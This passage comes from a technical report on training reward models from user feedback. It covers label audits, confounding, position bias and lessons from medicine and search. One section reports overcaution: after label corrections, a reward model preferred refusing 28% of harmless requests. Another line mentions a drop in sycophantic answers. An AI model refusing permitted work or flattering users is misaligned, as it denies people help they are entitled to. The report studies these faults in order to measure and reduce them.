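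The same caution applies to the earlier results of Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who trained a Mistral model on answers that users had praised. GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original in 78% of comparisons. But a model trained on randomly chosen conversations won 75%, so selecting for praise added only about three percentage points.

### WildReward

These experiments trained assistants without first training a reward model, but Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained one in *WILDREWARD*, using follow-up messages from WildChat. In a sample of 10,000 messages, their labelling model classified 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. For the full dataset, they sorted messages into five levels, from rejection to clear satisfaction, and discarded those that remained neutral, which left about 186,000 examples.

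Their reward model estimates the probability that an answer's label ℓ, from 1 (rejection) to 4 (clear satisfaction), exceeds each of the lower levels. The score is the expected label:

$$R(x,y) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} \Pr(\ell > k \mid x, y)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. This method uses the order of the levels without assuming they are equally spaced.

Peng and colleagues compared their eight-billion-parameter model with eight reward models that other groups had trained mostly on pairs of answers. The tests measure how often a reward model scores the better answer higher, or how well it picks the best of several.

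| Test | WildReward | Best of the eight others |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (general) | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, hard part (style favours the worse answer) | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correct answers | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

WildReward performed best where a polished style could hide a wrong answer. Training a Llama model with it raised the model's average score on six tests from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when training with one of the rival reward models. In another experiment, reward models were better when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users, which fits the idea that many ratings from a few people are less useful than they seem.

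However, users supplied only part of this signal. When a message was unclear, the instructions allowed the labelling model to use its own judgement of the answer, marking good answers as positive and poor ones as rejections. Peng and colleagues also relabelled 12,310 neutral cases as positive because the user had praised a nearby answer on the same topic, an assumption they had checked on 20 cases. Positive labels made up about one in 18 of the clear reactions in the first sample but, judging by their figures, nearly three in ten in the final dataset. The benchmark results show that the whole procedure can produce a useful reward model, but not how much of the model's performance came from user feedback.

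### How 572 labels changed a reward model

Peng and colleagues noticed that users often complained when the assistant had rightly refused a dangerous request. They had a language model look for such cases and corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the dataset. They then retrained a smaller reward model with and without the corrections and tested both versions. The first test paired a correct refusal of a sensitive request with a compliant answer, and the second paired a helpful answer to a harmless request with a refusal.

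| | With the corrections | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers to refuse sensitive requests | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Prefers to answer harmless requests | 72.0% | 97.0% |

A small number of wrong labels can matter because a reward model learns about refusals mainly from examples of refusals, which are rare. Suppose a dataset of 186,000 examples contains 800 refusals, of which 572 were justified but drew complaints, 200 were unjustified and drew complaints, and 28 drew praise. Only the 28 that drew praise, or 3.5% of the refusals, are labelled good. If the developer relabels the 572 as good, the share rises to 75%, although only about 0.3% of the dataset's labels have changed. People who ask for something dangerous seldom thank the assistant for refusing, so there are few correct labels to offset the wrong ones.

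Refusals also tend to share phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't", so a reward model can learn to score them all lower regardless of what the user asked. Because each test item compares a refusal with an answer, a moderate change in refusal scores can reverse many results at once.

The corrections seem to have raised the scores of refusals in general, so the reward model also preferred refusing 28% of harmless requests, up from 3%. The correction was still worthwhile, because the average of the two accuracies rose from 63% to 81%. But a developer who looked only at the refusal test would miss the new fault. The exact figures also look unstable, because accuracy on sensitive requests fell to 68.3% when the researchers kept the 572 corrections but left out the 12,310 extra positive labels.

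The users' complaints were probably sincere, and the labelling model read them correctly. The error was treating what a user wanted as a measure of what the assistant should have done. Meta's reward model for hearts similarly gave low scores to some correct refusals. A developer can reduce the risk by scoring refusals with a separate safety reward and including both justified and unjustified refusals in its training data.

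### Is text feedback too noisy to use?

Liu and colleagues concluded that text feedback helps developers understand users but is noisy as a learning signal. As part of their evidence, they used an existing reward model to compare new answers written with and without access to the user's complaint. For prompts from WildChat, the reward model scored the answer written with the complaint higher only 9% of the time. This rose to 44% when the complaint was included in the reward model's input.

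Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, who had proposed the categories, replied in September 2026 with *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They argue that the feedback is useful and that model judges fail to notice the improvement it brings. They had two language models revise 1,000 real answers that had drawn complaints, once after seeing the complaint and once without it. A stronger model then judged whether each revision had fixed the reported problem. In a separate comparison, the same judge chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the complaint.

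| | Larger model (Gemini 3 Flash) | Smaller model (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem fixed, with the complaint in view | 89% | 53% |
| Problem fixed, without the complaint | 70% | 26% |
| Judge prefers the revision made with the complaint | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Judge prefers the revision made without it | 55.4% | 51.8% |

The researchers also examined the cases where only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem. The judge still chose that revision in just 34% of these cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. The researchers suspect that a model struggles to recognise a correction it could not have made itself and gives too much weight to style.

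The real data support this only weakly. The judge that decided whether a problem was fixed could see the complaint, so it rewarded revisions for doing what the user had asked, whether or not that improved the answer. Its verdicts also agreed poorly with those of human readers (kappa of 0.24 on 63 cases). Many of the answers it counted as fixed may still have had the problem, and the other judge may have been right to reject them. Nobody checked the comparisons between revisions by hand, because the annotators found the answers too long and specialised.

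A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers had a model insert errors into 500 good answers in four ways, then write the feedback a user might give. Human readers agreed well with the verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the error (kappa 0.81). When only the revision made with feedback had fixed it, the judge chose that revision 55% of the time for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one. Model judges can therefore miss real corrections, which weakens the case that Liu and colleagues built on such judges, including GPT-4's scores for long questions. But the invented feedback was accurate by design, so the experiment cannot show how often real users are right.

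Much real feedback also applies only to the person who gives it. A model that screened the complaints in this study classified just 47.9% of them as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question, and a human reader agreed with 86% of a sample of its classifications. The other complaints are like that of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. That remark is useful for revising the recipe but harmful as a label for the original response. Suppose that 1,000 people receive the recipe, 50 complain that it is not vegan, 10 say thank you and the rest move on. Once the developer discards the neutral messages, five in six labels are negative, although 95% of the users did not complain.

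The dispute is therefore partly about how feedback is used, since it can help a model rewrite an answer even when it is a poor basis for scoring answers to other people. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) supports using it for rewriting. Its method compares a model's choice of words before and after it has seen the user's follow-up, and trains the model towards the choices it makes afterwards. Training this way on real WildChat conversations improved results on standard tests of alignment and instruction-following, without any praise or complaint labels.

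For scoring, the evidence favours combining text feedback with a more dependable signal. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) combines users' reactions with a check on whether the assistant completed the task. In tests with simulated users, this did better on average than the check alone, but mainly in settings where reactions were informative.

### Auditing the labels by hand

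A developer can find most of these faults by reading a few hundred well-chosen messages before training. The following procedure draws on the checks in these studies.

1. *Write rules for the difficult cases.* The instructions in *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a project that simulates users of coding assistants, separate a reaction against the assistant's work from the next step in a task, an answer to the assistant's question and new information. They also tell the labeller not to judge by tone alone. Vague categories produce poor agreement. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on a large study of ChatGPT users, human readers reached a kappa of only 0.13 when they rated the quality of interactions.

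2. *Sample each label separately, including "neutral".* Nam and colleagues read 50 messages per label and found that 85% of negative labels but only 69% of positive ones were right. A developer should take about 200 per label and record what share of the log each label covers.

3. *Take extra samples of rare cases that matter.* These include refusals, toxic prompts, pasted error messages and changes of subject. Peng and colleagues checked 100 random examples from their finished dataset and saw little noise. If the 572 faulty labels had still been there, a check of that size would have missed all of them about three times in four.

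4. *Have two people read each case without seeing the machine's label.* They need the whole conversation up to and including the follow-up, because a complaint may concern an earlier answer. The developer should calculate kappa for each kind of prompt and rewrite the rules where it is low.

5. *Ask three separate questions about each message.* Does it express a view of the previous answer? If so, is the user right? Would acting on it improve the answer for other people with the same request? The first question tests the labelling model, while the other two test whether the feedback is fit to serve as a reward. An expert may have to answer the second.

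6. *Estimate what the labels miss.* Suppose that a log of 10,000 follow-ups has 1,700 complaint labels and 8,200 neutral ones. The readers find that 85% of the complaint labels are right and that 10% of the neutral messages are really complaints. The labelling model has then found 1,445 complaints and missed 820:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{0.85 \times 1{,}700}{0.85 \times 1{,}700 + 0.10 \times 8{,}200} \approx 64\%$$

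With 200 neutral messages in the sample, the margin of error on the 10% is about 4 points, so recall could be between about 55% and 75%. A developer who read only the flagged messages would know the precision but not the recall.

7. *Compare error rates between kinds of answer, and repeat the audit after each major round of training.* A new policy may prompt reactions that the old rules do not cover, such as more thanks in reply to a friendlier tone.

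## Separating the effect of the answer from the effect of the user and the setting

A developer can read every label correctly and still credit an answer with a reaction that the user or the setting caused.

### What confounds a reward model

A reward model's input is the prompt, any earlier turns and the answer. It can adjust for factors in that input, for example by learning that users rate answers to legal questions strictly. Its confounders are the factors missing from the input that affect both the answer and the user's reaction.

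Let S be 1 if the user approves of the answer. Let C stand for all these hidden factors together. A reward model fitted to the log then estimates the first quantity below, but the developer wants the second:

$$\text{log:}\;\; \sum_c \Pr(S{=}1 \mid x,y,c)\,\Pr(c \mid x,y) \qquad\quad \text{effect of showing } y\text{:}\;\; \sum_c \Pr(S{=}1 \mid x,y,c)\,\Pr(c \mid x)$$

The two sums differ only in their weights. The sum from the log weights each kind of user by how often they received answer y, while the sum for the effect of showing y weights them by how often they send prompt x. If nearly everyone who received y was on a free account, the log mostly records what free users think of y. A factor that affects only users' reactions adds noise but no bias, because every answer then goes to the same mix of users. A factor that affects only which answer users receive adds no bias either.

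ChatGPT's recent history offers examples of most of the likely confounders:

- *Subscription tier.* According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), Plus and Pro subscribers got a model called Sol and free users got one called Luna. In OpenAI's tests on financial, medical and legal questions, Sol's answers contained errors about a sixth less often than Luna's. A raw comparison of approval rates would mix this difference with any difference between people who pay and people who don't.
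- *Routing.* OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, partly from the type and complexity of the conversation. The prompt shows much of what the router used. But users who reached their usage limit got a smaller model, and the prompt does not show that someone has been working for hours.
- *Memory and personalisation.* Some assistants store notes about a user and add them to the model's input. If the log leaves the notes out, the reward model can't tell that an answer pleased someone because it mentioned their allergy.
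- *Interface.* OpenAI launched GPT-6 in ChatGPT together with a new interface for visual and interactive answers, and Moon (2026), in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*, reported the launch in October. A reward model that reads only text could credit the wording with approval that a chart had earned.
- *Time.* In November, Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, described users who were upset at losing the old model and called its replacement inferior. Some thumbs-downs from that week may be protests against the change.

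A reward model can learn the effect of subscription tier even if its data has no field for tier. If users on different tiers get different models, and those models format their answers differently, the formatting indicates which model wrote an answer and therefore who probably read it.

### How the better version can look worse

Suppose version X of an assistant serves 900 paying users and 100 free users, and version Y serves 100 paying and 900 free. Every user gives one rating.

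| Users who approve | Version X | Version Y |
|---|---|---|
| Paying | 540 of 900 (60%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Free | 95 of 100 (95%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| All | 635 of 1,000 (63.5%) | 860 of 1,000 (86%) |
| Both groups weighted equally | 77.5% | 70% |

X has higher approval in both groups, but Y is 22.5 points ahead overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. It happens because free users in this example approve of almost any answer, and Y serves more of them. The last row weights the two groups equally, since the log contains 1,000 users of each kind, and so gives the approval each version would have received if it had served everyone. X then leads by 7.5 points, which means confounding shifted the comparison by 30 points.

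X leads Y whatever the share of paying users, so the result does not depend on weighting the two groups equally. If that share is w, approval is (95 − 35w)% for X and (90 − 40w)% for Y. X therefore leads by 5 + 5w percentage points, which is between 5 and 10.

Suppose X writes in bullet points and Y in paragraphs, and a developer fits a reward model to these ratings with the single-answer loss. The model learns the log odds of approval, which are 0.55 for bullet points and 1.82 for paragraphs. It therefore scores paragraphs 1.26 higher, and training pushes the policy towards them. Bullet points should in fact score higher, by 0.41 for paying users and 0.75 for free users.

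If the log records each user's tier, the developer can compare the versions within tiers. But this works only if both paying and free users saw both versions. *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* (Schock, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 went to paying customers first, with no date for free users. A log from those weeks contains no reactions from free users to GPT-6.2, and they cannot be calculated from the rest of the data. Tier may also be only one of several confounders, and the medical guidance *COSMOS-E* points out that statistical adjustment assumes all of them have been measured.

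### Preferences as the outcomes of an experiment

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, apply the same reasoning to data in which users choose between two answers. They treat the prompt x and the answers y and y′ as a treatment, like a drug, and the choice L as its outcome. Each user has a potential choice L(x; y, y′) for every combination of texts, but the log records only the choice for the texts that the user saw. Three assumptions are enough to make the recorded choices informative about the others:

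1. *Consistency.* The recorded choice is the one the user would make if shown those texts.
2. *Unconfoundedness.* As in Kireyev's condition for single answers, which texts a user sees is unrelated to the choices that user would make.
3. *Positivity.* Every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing. When the analyst compares users of the same kind, each kind must have some chance of seeing every combination, a condition called *overlap*.

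Under these assumptions, the average potential choice equals the average that the log records for the same texts:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y')] = \mathbb{E}[L \mid X=x,\, Y=y,\, Y'=y']$$

The third assumption cannot realistically hold for exact texts, since almost every answer is unique. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two assumptions about features such as accuracy, tone and length. The features must capture everything in the texts that affects the reward, and every combination of features must be possible. These assumptions are still hard to satisfy. Questions about work tend to get formal answers, so a log may contain few informal answers to them. Complete answers are rarely short, so it is hard to learn how much users value completeness and brevity separately.

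The second assumption can fail whenever people write their own prompts. In the paper's example, medical experts ask about niche topics and like the jargon-filled answers they receive. A reward model that has no information about who is asking may learn that jargon is good in medical answers generally, and then score it highly in answers to patients.

### What happens when features or goals overlap too little

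The first experiment in the paper tests what happens when two good qualities usually occur together. It uses UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers scored for truthfulness and for following instructions. The researchers generated preferences with a formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. They trained reward models on sets of 15,000 pairs, varying the correlation between the two qualities, and tested them on new pairs. Some test pairs resembled the training data, while in others one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

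| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Guessing would score 50%. Accuracy on similar pairs hardly changes, so a developer who tested only on those would miss most of the problem. Only conflicting pairs show how users trade one quality against the other. If the differences in quality follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is

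$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

The share of conflicting pairs is 50% with no correlation, 30% at a correlation of 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so 30% is the realistic figure. More data would help, because conflicting pairs are a minority but do occur.

The second experiment adds confounding by the user's goal. It uses HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which raters judged responses to one set of prompts for helpfulness and responses to another set for harmlessness. Other researchers had already added artificial labels for how each pair of responses would be judged under the opposite goal, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how often a user's goal matched the type of prompt. When they match 100% of the time, users who care about harmlessness write only the prompts meant to provoke harm, while at 50% the goal and the type of prompt are unrelated.

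They gave every reward model the user's goal. The simplest design took the goal as an additional input. The most elaborate had a separate output for each goal and a second network that predicted the goal from the reward model's internal representation of the text. They trained the reward model to make those predictions fail, to remove clues about the type of prompt that had no bearing on quality.

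| Goal matched prompt type in training | Simple design: matching cases | Simple design: mismatched cases | Elaborate design: matching cases | Elaborate design: mismatched cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 63.7% | 56.7% | 67.9% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

As confounding grew, accuracy on matching cases rose. A test set held back from the same log would contain mostly matching cases, so the usual test would have favoured the most confounded data. On mismatched cases, the elaborate design was no better than the simple one when there were no mismatched examples in training. When 10% of the examples were mismatched, it gained 5.4 points, about half the improvement from 50%. A developer may therefore benefit considerably from randomising a small part of its traffic.

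These results come from small networks on top of a fixed language model, with partly artificial labels, so the effects may differ in size in a commercial reward model. The researchers acknowledge that they gave the models each user's goal, which a real log does not record.

They conclude that better model designs have limited benefit and that developers should change how they collect data. They suggest generating two answers that differ in a single feature, such as length, and asking users to choose. If users prefer the shorter answer, length is the likely reason. They would also ask some users to explain their choices, ask more questions where the reward model is least certain, and balance the tests across groups of users. All of this requires a model that can vary one feature while leaving the rest alone, which is difficult when shortening an answer also means removing content.

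### Position and presentation in web search

An answer's position can also affect how people react to it. Search engine developers met this problem early because they wanted to learn from clicks on results they had ranked themselves. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked the eyes of students using Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first much more often.

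Students might have clicked the first result more often simply because Google had put the better one first. In a second phase, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some students and asked judges which was more relevant. Across the normal and swapped lists, when the first result was better, students clicked it in 36 of 64 cases and the second in 4. When the second was better, they still clicked the first in 19 of 56 cases and the second in only 13. The samples are small, but the results suggest that clicks reflect both relevance and trust in the search engine's order.

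Other students saw Google's ten results in reverse order. They clicked on less relevant pages, so a click also depends on the alternatives. Similarly, a person used to a weak assistant might approve of an answer that would disappoint someone used to a strong one.

Joachims and colleagues found that clicks were more dependable when treated as comparisons between results. If someone skips one result and clicks a lower one, the clicked result is probably better. In the first phase, this rule agreed with the judges 81% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 90% of the time. But Radlinski and Joachims noticed in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* that every preference collected this way favours a lower result over a higher one, so a learning system can satisfy all of them by reversing the list.

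The same problem arises when an assistant lets users ask for a second attempt. If the developer records a preference only when someone keeps the second answer, every pair favours the later one. If second attempts also come from a different model or setting, a reward model can learn to prefer the style of that model or setting, regardless of the quality of the answers.

To correct for position, Radlinski and Joachims swapped neighbouring results at random, with probability one half, and counted clicks only on the lower result of each pair. Each result is then in the lower position half the time, so position affects both equally. They tried this for about three months on a search engine for academic articles, with 44,399 queries. They also inserted the fiftieth result near the top at random, expecting it to be less relevant than the results around it. Users clicked it less often than the genuine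 top results shown in the same position, as expected if the method works.

*Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) describes swaps of this kind as a completely randomised experiment, because a result's position no longer depends on its relevance. Such swaps can also correct a developer's estimate of the bias. In *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022), a website for hiring professionals found that position mattered much less than its earlier, non-random data had suggested. It had been overvaluing people low on the list and undervaluing those near the top. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (2018) reports that recommendations near the top drew more clicks even when their order was random, although a position's click rate rose by 29% on average when the most relevant item landed there.

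### Two answers for the same user

For an assistant, the equivalent is to show one user two answers and choose at random which goes on the left. The user's subscription, stored notes and mood, and the day, are then the same for both answers. These factors can affect the choice only by changing which answer the user really prefers.

Position can still matter, and the Bradley-Terry model can include it. Let d be the true difference in score between answers A and B, and b the advantage of the left-hand place. The probability that the user chooses A is σ(d + b) when A is on the left and σ(d − b) when it is on the right. With random placement, the average is

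$$\Pr(\text{choose } A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(d+b) + \sigma(d-b)\big]$$

With random placement, the share of users who choose A is above one half exactly when A is better. Suppose A's advantage d is 0.5 and the position effect b is 1. Without the position effect, 62% of users would choose A. If the product always put A on the right, only 38% would, and B would look better. Random placement gives 60%, so A still wins, but the difference is slightly understated. A developer who logs the position can estimate b and correct this understatement too.

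Randomizing the order of two answers makes the comparison fair only if they are otherwise presented alike. If one arrives ten seconds earlier or includes a chart, users may be reacting to the speed or the chart.

It also doesn't make the people who choose representative of all users. Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, is free, requires no registration and does not pay its users, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Its voters are therefore people who sought out a site for testing chatbots. Inside a product, some users will skip the question. Imagine that 80% of the users who send a certain prompt are beginners, 70% of whom prefer a simple answer, and the rest are experts, 80% of whom prefer a detailed one. Overall, 60% of users prefer the simple answer. If 2% of beginners and 10% of experts choose, experts make more than half of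 the choices, and the detailed answer wins 58% of them, even though every recorded choice is genuine and free of confounding.

Using the reward model on other prompts raises a related problem. Random order allows a fair comparison of two answers to an expert's question, but the developer cannot tell from that comparison whether a beginner with a different question would make the same trade-off. For this reason, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar find confounding even in data made entirely of pairs.

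### Looking for confounding in an existing log

Most logs contain single answers that were not randomly assigned. Several tests can detect confounding in such logs, but none can rule it out.

A developer can start by counting how many users of each tier, language and level of activity received each model version. If no users in a group received a version, the log can't show how that group reacts to it. The developer can then train one simple classifier to predict a user's tier from the prompt alone and another to predict it from the prompt and the answer. If the second is more accurate, the answer contains information about the user's tier that the prompt doesn't. Tier is then a confounder if users in different tiers also react differently to similar answers. This test covers only factors that the log records.

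Comparing each user's ratings of two versions removes lasting differences in how generously people rate, because someone who gives thumbs-ups freely probably does so for every version. Suppose 400 users each rated versions X and Y once. If 120 liked only X and 80 liked only Y, X is probably better, because a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. The other 200, who liked both or neither, provide little evidence about which version is better.

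This method needs user identifiers, and it leaves out anyone who saw only one version. It also doesn't remove influences that change over time. For example, someone who switches to a smaller model after reaching a usage limit is also working later in the day and is further into a task. If everyone used Y before X, a seasonal change could be mistaken for an improvement from Y to X. The comparison is more convincing if some users moved from X to Y and others from Y to X.

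One way to detect bias is to check outcomes that the answer could not have caused, which epidemiologists call negative controls. *Long COVID after breakthrough SARS-CoV-2 infection* checked whether infected patients also seemed to have more ingrown toenails and hearing-aid fittings, for which there was no reason to expect a link. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) say that the exposure must not cause the negative control outcome, and that this outcome must be open to the same biases as the outcome of interest. They also advise researchers to decide beforehand what result would count as no effect.

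For an assistant, a good candidate is how users rated an older version before the developer assigned them to X or Y. Suppose that everyone in the earlier example had used version W a month before, and that 55% of paying users and 92% of free users approved of it. The people who later got X would have approved of W 58.7% of the time, and those who later got Y 88.3% of the time. Neither X nor Y can have caused this 30-point gap, so the two groups must have differed before the assignment. The gap disappears within each tier, which suggests that tier accounts for it.

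The long COVID study also compared people who received a flu vaccine on odd-numbered dates with those who received one on even-numbered dates, which should make no difference. A developer can similarly split a log by odd and even minutes. A clear difference in approval between the two halves would suggest a fault in the data or margins of error that are too narrow, perhaps because some users appear many times.

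A reassuring result from a negative control is weaker evidence than an alarming one. *Negative controls*, a separate paper on the limits of the method, explains that two opposite biases can cancel and hide confounding. An alarming result shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause, because selection or measurement error can also produce it.

**Watching what happens when routing changes.** A score that measures the quality of an answer should stay about the same when different users receive that kind of answer. Suppose the developer in the example starts splitting each tier equally between X and Y. Approval of X rises from 63.5% to 77.5% and approval of Y falls from 86% to 70%, although neither version has changed. The old ranking must have come from the mix of users. If reward models trained before and after the change disagree about which style is better, at least one of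 them has probably learned the effect of the user mix as well as the quality of the answers.

Real products rarely change this cleanly. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in August 2026, paying users got their new model and a slider for how long it should think on the same day. Free users got their new model over the following days and unlimited text chats a week later. When release dates are staggered like this, a developer can compare users who have the new model with users who still have the old one. If approval rises from 60% to 64% among users with the new model, but also from 70% to 73% among users who kept the old one, most of the first group's rise probably has another cause.

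Randomised tests make the check easier. In an early A/B test of GPT-5, OpenAI found that sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. Because they fell in both groups, a change in the mix of free and paying users can't account for the drop.

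## When repurposed data misled in medicine, search and advertising, and when it did not

Randomised tests can also reveal how wrong an analysis of existing records was. Researchers in medicine, web search and advertising have made such comparisons for longer than AI developers. In each case below, people reused records that others had created for a different purpose, and researchers could then check the result against better evidence.

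| Records | Original purpose | New use | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health spending | Paying for care | Choosing patients who need extra help | Signs of illness in the same patients |
| Google searches | Answering queries | Estimating how much flu is about | Official counts of visits to doctors |
| Hospital laboratory tests | Treating patients | Studying biology and predicting survival | When and how often staff ordered the tests |
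| Facebook's user and advert records | Delivering adverts | Estimating how many sales adverts cause | Randomised experiments |
| Insurance claims | Paying bills | Estimating the effects of medicines | Randomised trials |

### Health spending as a stand-in for need

Many US health systems buy algorithms that identify patients with complex conditions so that staff can give them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used algorithm that scored patients by how much their care was likely to cost. Cost looked like a convenient stand-in for need because sick people usually cost more to treat than healthy ones and spending data were already available.

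Black patients had poorer access to care and therefore cost less than equally ill White patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

More accurate cost predictions would not have solved the problem. Suppose each chronic condition adds $2,000 a year to a White patient's costs and $1,500 to a Black patient's, and the programme admits anyone who will cost at least $12,000. A White patient then needs six conditions to qualify and a Black patient needs eight, even if the algorithm predicts costs perfectly. The real algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, so the usual accuracy test did not reveal the problem.

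Applying the relevance criterion for outcomes would have revealed the error. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* calls this error label bias and recommends checking whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. This requires measuring illness independently of spending and comparing the two within each group of patients.

The check doesn't need a large sample. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating* describes a later test on 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, with equal numbers of Black and White patients. The test compared total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions as possible targets, and the sample was large enough to identify the least biased. A developer choosing between hearts, thumbs-ups and follow-up messages could compare them in the same way on about a thousand expert-reviewed answers.

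Health records could still be useful for this purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues went on to build a fairer and more accurate version of the algorithm, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The same article notes that the original finding concerns one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The figure of 46.5% may not apply elsewhere, but the same bias should arise wherever some groups find it harder to get care and an algorithm treats their lower spending as a sign of good health.

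### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes that share, typically about two weeks late. Search data is available immediately, so it could provide an earlier estimate.

In early 2013, the Google Flu Trends estimate was more than double the CDC's figure. It was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013, and it overestimated flu levels in the 2011–12 season by more than half. Projecting forward from CDC reports that were already three weeks old would have been more accurate.

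One cause was the original design. Google's engineers had searched 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some will match by accident. If an unrelated term had a one-in-a-million chance of tracking the flu closely, about 50 would do so. Terms that people search for mainly in winter have a much better chance, and the engineers had to remove terms about high school basketball by hand. The first version was apparently still detecting winter as well as flu, and it missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which arrived out of season.

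The engineers updated the model in 2009, so the later errors need another explanation. News coverage of a severe flu season can't account for two years of overestimates, though it may have led some healthy people to search for flu. A more likely cause is that Google kept changing its search engine, with 86 reported changes in June and July 2012 alone. Google said in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "cough". Someone with an ordinary cold might then look up flu treatments because Google had suggested flu. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell a cold from flu rose and fell with the model's errors. This evidence is indirect because Google never published the 45 search terms in the model.

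A timeliness check would have covered this if Google had repeated it after each change to the product. The same problem can affect assistants. If a developer adds buttons that suggest follow-up questions, users will ask more of them, and a labelling model may label the extra questions as complaints that the answer was incomplete.

The searches still contained useful information. These are the average errors on data that the models had not seen, all on the same scale:

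| Source of the estimate | Average error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends alone | 0.486 |
| Older CDC reports, adjusted for the season | 0.311 |
| Both, with a correction for Google's recent errors | 0.232 |

The correction works because the errors followed a pattern in which an overestimate one week made another likely the next. Combining Google Flu Trends with the CDC reports cut the error by about half compared with Google Flu Trends alone, and by a quarter compared with the CDC reports alone. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, who had written a well-known critique of Google Flu Trends, added in *Twitter: Big Data Opportunities—Response* (2014) that its problems are not inherent in large datasets and that many projects avoid them.

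### Laboratory tests that record the doctor's worry

Hospital staff order laboratory tests to treat patients, and researchers reuse the results to study disease. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined how hospital processes affect the records of 272 common types of test. The hour at which staff ordered a test predicted whether the patient would die, in some cases better than the result did.

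The review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains why. Staff normally take blood early in the morning so the results are ready for doctors' rounds three or four hours later. A test outside those hours often means that somebody was worried about the patient. The recorded time therefore reflects a doctor's judgement, which draws on much information that laboratory tests don't measure.

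Researchers using hospital records can mistake the hospital's routine for patients' biology. In one set of critically ill patients, blood glucose seemed to follow a 24-hour rhythm, which researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work found that at least part of the rhythm arose because sicker patients were tested more often.

The same habit distorts samples. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia, grouped by the standard classes anaesthetists use to grade patients' health. Severely ill patients (class 4) had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as healthy ones (class 1), and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders. If a hospital had 900 healthy patients with one day of results each and 100 severely ill patients with five, the severely ill would be 10% of the patients but account for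 36% of the days. A researcher who kept only patients with plenty of data would end up with a still sicker group. Checking what is missing and why (the completeness criterion) should reveal this bias, since healthy people's records have gaps because they need less care.

The timing of a medical test can mislead in some uses and not in others. A hospital can reasonably use it to predict which patients are in danger tonight. But the hospital would not save lives by no longer ordering tests at three in the morning, because the order reflects the danger without causing it. Training a policy resembles the second use, since training changes the policy's answers in order to change the reaction to them. The farewells that drew hearts at Meta were the same kind of signal as the timing of a test.

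Medical models that predict illness from laboratory data face the same problem. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* warns that doctors often order tests because they already suspect something, and that the pattern of missing tests may carry clinical information. The researchers ran control analyses to estimate how much of their model's performance came from such patterns. A developer could similarly train a second model on everything except the answer, such as the hour, the number of earlier turns and whether the user had reacted before. If that model predicts thumbs-ups nearly as well as the reward model, the reward model may have learned little about answers.

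### What adverts cause, according to logs and experiments

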